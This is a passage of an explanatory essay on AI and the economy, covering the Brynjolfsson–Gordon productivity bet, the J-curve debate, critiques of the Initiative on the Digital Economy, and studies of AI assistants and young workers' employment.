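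Brynjolfsson argued from the J-curve that companies had spent the 2010s making investments that the statistics missed, and that the returns would start to appear in the 2020s. Gordon thought AI was spreading too gradually to change the trend. Companies had already used it for years, for instance to answer customers' calls, and productivity growth had stayed slow.

At first Gordon was ahead. FXStreet's *Firm productivity gains helping the inflation fight* put average productivity growth since before the pandemic at 1.6 percent through the second quarter of 2024. A year later the average was exactly 1.8 percent, according to investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025). By January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which publishes the official figures, reported an average of 2.0 percent.

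The September 2026 release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 2.1 percent a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Combining the two figures gives an average of about 2.2 percent:

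1. Growth of 2.1 percent a year for 6.5 years, followed by one quarter at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, makes productivity about 15.5 percent higher than at the end of 2019.
2. Spread over 6.75 years, that is just under 2.2 percent a year.
3. Growth of 1.8 percent a year for the full ten years would make productivity about 19.5 percent higher.
4. To reach that level by the end of 2029, productivity has to grow by only about 1.1 percent a year from now on.

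Brynjolfsson is therefore well ahead. For Gordon to win, growth would have to be slower than it was from 2007 to 2019, when it averaged 1.5 percent. Revisions could still change this, and they have already helped Brynjolfsson. In August 2025 the official figure for growth over the year to the second quarter was 1.3 percent, but the Bureau now puts it at 2.1 percent.

Gordon was right that slow growth would outlast the early excitement about AI, but his 2014 forecast now looks too low, even allowing for the whole economy usually growing a little more slowly than the business sector. Still, growth of about 2.1 percent only matches the US average since 1947 and is well short of the 1995–2004 boom, so Gordon could lose the bet without AI having produced unusual growth.

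Workers haven't gained much from the improvement lately, either. In the second quarter of 2026 their share of business output was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier, while productivity was 2.2 percent higher. Brynjolfsson and McAfee described this kind of gap in *The Second Machine Age*.

### Is AI behind the faster growth?

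In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025 and argued that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase."

The official figures have since weakened that argument. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but by September it had cut the figure to 1.6 percent. It now estimates that productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that growth measured over four quarters fell from 2.9 percent in early 2026 to 2.1 percent by the third quarter. These rates are respectable, but they don't show growth speeding up as AI use spreads.

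Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, is more cautious than Brynjolfsson. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, he put growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If that lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7 percent higher than otherwise. But the pickup began months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. People had also been changing jobs and starting businesses more often since the pandemic. Syverson concluded that AI was probably not the only thing that started the faster growth, although it may be contributing now.

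Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are more skeptical. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mostly about timing.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) put the current trend higher, at 2.5 percent, which would rival the strong years from 1997 to 2005. Estimates vary partly because a few good or bad quarters can shift a short trend. If Acemoglu is right that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP, the effect will be too small to detect in such noisy national figures.

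Comparing industries is more informative. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, and checked whether the change was larger where more companies used AI. It was, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI, and excluding retail more than doubles the correlation. Syverson acknowledged that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. The later period also starts in 2019, so some of the improvement in the sectors that now use the most AI may have come before they used it.

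For the same reason, a win for Brynjolfsson would not prove the J-curve. The bet is about how fast measured productivity grows, whatever the cause. Remote work, new businesses or better matches between workers and jobs could push the average above 1.8 percent without AI. Even if AI were responsible, the tools might have saved time from the start, with no long period of hidden investment beforehand.

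### Could any evidence count against the J-curve?

A critic could object that the J-curve fits any outcome, since it can explain slow growth as companies still investing and fast growth as the results of that investment. The objection has some merit. Syverson wrote in August that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was widely used, this would not show that AI was having no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the promise of early-stage technologies is hard to disprove until decades have passed.

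Economists can test the theory, but they need better data than national averages. Growth looks too slow only when uncounted investment rises faster than output, so economists could ask companies how many hours their employees spend on retraining and reorganizing for AI. If the hours were few, or steady from year to year, the J-curve could not explain a slow period.

Economists could also test the theory by following individual companies. If it is right, companies that retrain workers and reorganize when they adopt AI should look less productive at first and later overtake similar companies that only bought the software. If they were not ahead after ten years, that would be strong evidence against the theory. It would also be evidence against the theory if the companies that only bought the software got most of the gains straight away, because reorganizing is supposed to cause the delay.

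Syverson says measured productivity can stay too low for well over a decade after a new technology arrives. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a supporter of this view could still be asking for patience in the mid-2030s. A fair test would need someone to say in advance which companies should improve, by how much and by when.

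## Was the Initiative too alarmed about jobs, or too optimistic about technology?

Some economists thought Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the Initiative's founders, frightened people about jobs without good evidence. Others thought the two men expected too much of technology and paid too little attention to who controls it.

### The case that the fears were exaggerated

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) quoted the warning in *The Second Machine Age* that there had never been a worse time to have only ordinary skills. He thought journalists and even experts exaggerated how much machines replace people and overlooked how machines can make the remaining human work more valuable. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of Americans with jobs rose over the century.

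His explanation is that most work consists of several steps, and a product is often only as good as the weakest step. Suppose a machine does one step and a person does another, and the product fails if either step fails. If the machine works half the time, raising the person's success rate from 50 to 60 percent raises the share of good products from 25 to 30 percent. If the machine always works, the same improvement raises the share from 50 to 60 percent, which adds twice as many good products.

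Bank tellers were his main example. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were only part of the reason teller jobs grew. Teller employment has fallen since 2010 as customers have moved to online banking.

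Autor accepted that machines don't always help the workers who remain. For example, a construction worker who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will probably earn less. Autor also agreed that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. He disagreed with Brynjolfsson and McAfee mainly about how much machines would soon be able to do.

The Initiative brought this criticism of its founders to a wider audience by publishing a short version by Autor (2016) as one of its own research briefs. In it, he argued that computer science was not about to overcome the remaining barriers to automating abstract and manual work. That forecast has held up poorly for office work. His economic argument doesn't depend on the forecast, but it matters less as fewer steps in a job are left for people to do.

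The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to labor unions, was harsher. Its review, *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, praised the 2014 book's account of digital technology but rejected its explanation of weak job growth. If each worker produces 2 percent more than last year, the economy has to grow by more than 2 percent before employers need extra workers. In the 2000s the economy often didn't grow fast enough, and EPI blamed the collapse of two asset bubbles and an inadequate policy response.

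The productivity figures support EPI on this point. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have risen unusually fast, but its growth slowed after about 2005. Jobs also came back once the economy had recovered, and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in late 2019, the lowest rate in half a century.

EPI argued that the usual technological explanation for wage inequality didn't fit the timing. If computers were making educated workers more valuable, the pay gap between college graduates and everyone else should have widened quickly as computers spread. But it grew by only 5 percentage points after 1995, a third of its growth over the previous 16 years. Executive pay and finance accounted for two-thirds of the rise in incomes at the very top. This is good evidence against a simple explanation based on technology and education, but it doesn't rule out technology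 as one cause among several, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee had said it was not the only one.

### Did computers make industries more productive?

The first book, *Race Against the Machine*, implied that companies that use computers heavily should produce more with fewer people. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues tested this on American manufacturing from 1980 to 2009 in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014). They ranked 387 industries by the share of investment that went to computers, then tracked sales per worker, adjusted for price changes.

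The result favored the book almost entirely because of the industries that make computers. With those included, industries well above average in computer investment (by one standard deviation) raised their output per worker by about 10 percent more per decade than average industries did. Among the other 359 industries, the advantage was at most a few percent in the late 1990s, and it had disappeared by 2009.

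Acemoglu and colleagues then tried a broader measure that counted 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that used more of them did raise output per worker faster, but only until about 1999. Their output still fell relative to other industries, and their employment fell more. If technology was cutting costs, these industries should have been selling more. The timing also didn't fit the book's argument, because the relative job losses stopped around 2000, just when the book said technology was weakening employment across the country.

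The study covers only manufacturing, and comparing industries can't detect a change that affects all of them equally. Brynjolfsson's later explanation, that the benefits arrive after a long delay, could account for some of the missing productivity. But thirty years is a long time to wait, and a delay would not explain why output fell.

### The case that they trusted technology too much

Those results cast some doubt on the book's hopes as well as its fears. Robert Atkinson, who led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors faster innovation, criticized the 2014 book as both too optimistic about technology and too alarmed about jobs. In *Choosing A Future* (Atkinson, 2014), he argued that the evidence didn't justify its utopian view of technology, and that its warnings about job losses would encourage the public and policymakers to slow innovation. The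 two criticisms are consistent, because if Brynjolfsson and McAfee overestimated how fast technology was improving, they would have overestimated both the wealth it would create and the jobs it would destroy.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT Sloan, made a different criticism of technological optimism. They accept that technology can be powerful, but argue that workers benefit only if new machines leave them useful work and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods mostly enriched landowners and the Church. In the early Industrial Revolution, textile machines multiplied output while wages barely rose. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, as new industries created new kinds of work and workers won the right to vote and organize.

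In their 2015 open letter, Brynjolfsson and McAfee asked business leaders to create broad opportunity. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that business leaders will do so unless workers and governments can make them.

Critics also complain that the near-term policies in *The Second Machine Age*, such as more skilled immigration, were what technology executives already wanted. None of them would strengthen unions. But many economists support the same policies for other reasons, so the overlap is weak evidence of industry influence.

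The Initiative's funding and its researchers' business interests are a better reason for concern. In the brief that carried Autor's criticism, the Initiative described foundations, private donors and corporate members as "critical to the success of the IDE." Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock also co-founded Workhelix, which analyzes jobs task by task to advise businesses on where to use AI, so they have a financial interest in companies finding such analysis useful. These ties don't show that their research is wrong, and some of it, including Brynjolfsson's recent work on young workers, is not good publicity for AI. But the ties do make independent checks of the research more important.

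### How to favor tools that help workers

Brynjolfsson's fullest answer to the question of power is "The Turing Trap" (2022), an essay he wrote at Stanford. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is a poor goal for AI. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots, clothes and free time, but no vaccines or airplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

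His other reason is bargaining power. An employer who can't produce anything without workers has to share the proceeds with them. Once a machine can do the same work, the employer can refuse any wage above the machine's cost. If this happens across the economy, workers also lose political influence, because the owners of the machines no longer need their cooperation. He calls this a trap because by the time people want to redistribute the gains, they may be too weak to insist on it.

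Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to test machines against people, and managers find it easier to replace a worker in an existing process than to invent a new one. The United States government generally taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. A company that earns a billion dollars with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that it wouldn't generate if it earned the same amount with no employees. Brynjolfsson would tax the two more equally, or even tax work less than capital. He still held this view in August 2026, when he told The Washington Post that the federal government was in effect guiding managers to replace workers with machines (quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

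In "Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have a similar aim but a stricter standard. They think a tool should make human skill and expertise more valuable, not just help someone do a task, and that the most reliable way to do this is to create new tasks for people. A tool that lets beginners do an expert's work helps the beginners but may lower the expert's pay, as Autor and Thompson's research on expertise implies. The three also want government to help develop better tools, especially in health care and education, where it already pays many of the bills.

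Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, object that a technology that automates one person's work often augments another's. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of the streets that London taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, but it also allowed many people without that knowledge to drive for a living. A government that discouraged such tools would protect the experts at the expense of everyone else.

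This is a serious problem for any policy that requires officials to label a tool as one kind or the other. It is less of a problem for Brynjolfsson's tax proposal, which would simply make it cheaper to employ people. But the tax change would do little to steer developers toward better tools, because tools that assist workers and tools that replace them are both capital.

### What happened when customer service workers got an AI assistant

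Customer service is a good place to test these arguments. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent on average. For beginners and less-skilled agents the gain was about 30 percent, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*. The best agents became slightly faster, but their work got slightly worse.

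The study also found evidence that agents learned from the assistant. A chart in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows agents with access solving about 3.2 problems an hour after ten months, compared with 2.6 for agents who never had it. The evidence suggests that the software spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. This supports Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, because the tool automated part of the experts' skill and augmented the beginners.

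The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had similar results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that an assistant made agents faster and customers happier on average, with the largest gains among weaker agents. The assistant did not reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent more time away from each chat.

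Neither result shows whether AI will create or destroy jobs. If agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour, a company needs about 13 percent fewer hours to solve the same number. It will employ fewer agents unless better or cheaper service brings in enough extra work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records offer a more direct test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of employers with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers, all at Stanford, divided occupations into five groups by task exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

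Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. The affected occupations include software development and customer service. Older workers show no comparable gap, so the customer service workers most at risk seem to be the kind the AI assistant helped most.

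Companies mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing people, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly used it to learn or to improve their own work, young workers' employment did not decline in the same way. That fits Brynjolfsson's preference for AI that augments workers, although Claude itself sorted the conversations into these two types of use, and occupations differ in many other ways.

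Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained from experience. New graduates have plenty of book knowledge and little experience. If this is right, more schooling alone, the traditional response to technological change, may protect young workers less than it used to.

### Is AI the cause?

Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet offered the best-known alternative explanation, rising interest rates, in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR reports that two studies found hiring in exposed occupations already falling during those months. Other critics blamed remote work, the pandemic or overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that whatever was behind the decline, it was "not going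 away."

He and his co-authors tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Employers followed since 2018 | Employers followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
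| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little, though the interest-rate measure relies on data from before 2020 and may not suit office jobs well. Adjusting for education reduces it much more. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance in both samples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects work, because AI replaces what people learn in school. In that case, adjusting for education would hide some of AI's effect. The data can't show which interpretation is right.

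The pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, then lost ground. By late 2022 they were back to their earlier relative position, and they kept falling, so the decline since then is more than a return to normal. SIEPR adds that in an earlier version with extra controls, the losses became notable only in 2024. That timing weakens the case that AI caused the first declines but strengthens the case that it caused the later ones, since by then AI was better and more companies used it.

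A larger problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most about education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but young workers may also have found jobs at employers outside the ADP sample. Outsiders can't check the individual records, although the researchers publish results by occupation every month. ADP helps fund Brynjolfsson's lab and can review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

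Studies of companies that use AI are more reassuring. According to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), a study of more than 21,000 American companies found that those that spent the most on AI increased entry-level employment by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. The economist Anders Humlum cites this as evidence against the idea that AI reduces hiring. But companies that are already growing may buy more AI, and they may be taking business from competitors that are cutting jobs.

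In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This is compatible with the payroll study, because graduates who can't get a job exposed to AI may take other work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2 percent.

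### The whole economy

Across all ages, employment in the ADP sample rose by 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. SIEPR found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In September, Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported that the latest employment figures still showed no surge in losses from AI, and that The Economist credited AI with creating a million American jobs.

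Brynjolfsson agrees, saying in the August interview quoted by Slashdot that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction." He expects much more capable AI and faster productivity growth by 2030, with unemployment still in its historical range. This forecast is much calmer than the one many readers took from his first book. MIT News quotes Autor as saying that the country is running out of workers, not jobs, and that the concern should be whether the jobs reward expertise.

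Low unemployment could still hide a problem that takes years to appear. Brynjolfsson warns that if companies stop hiring beginners, they will later lack experienced workers, and no single company has much reason to train people its competitors can then hire.
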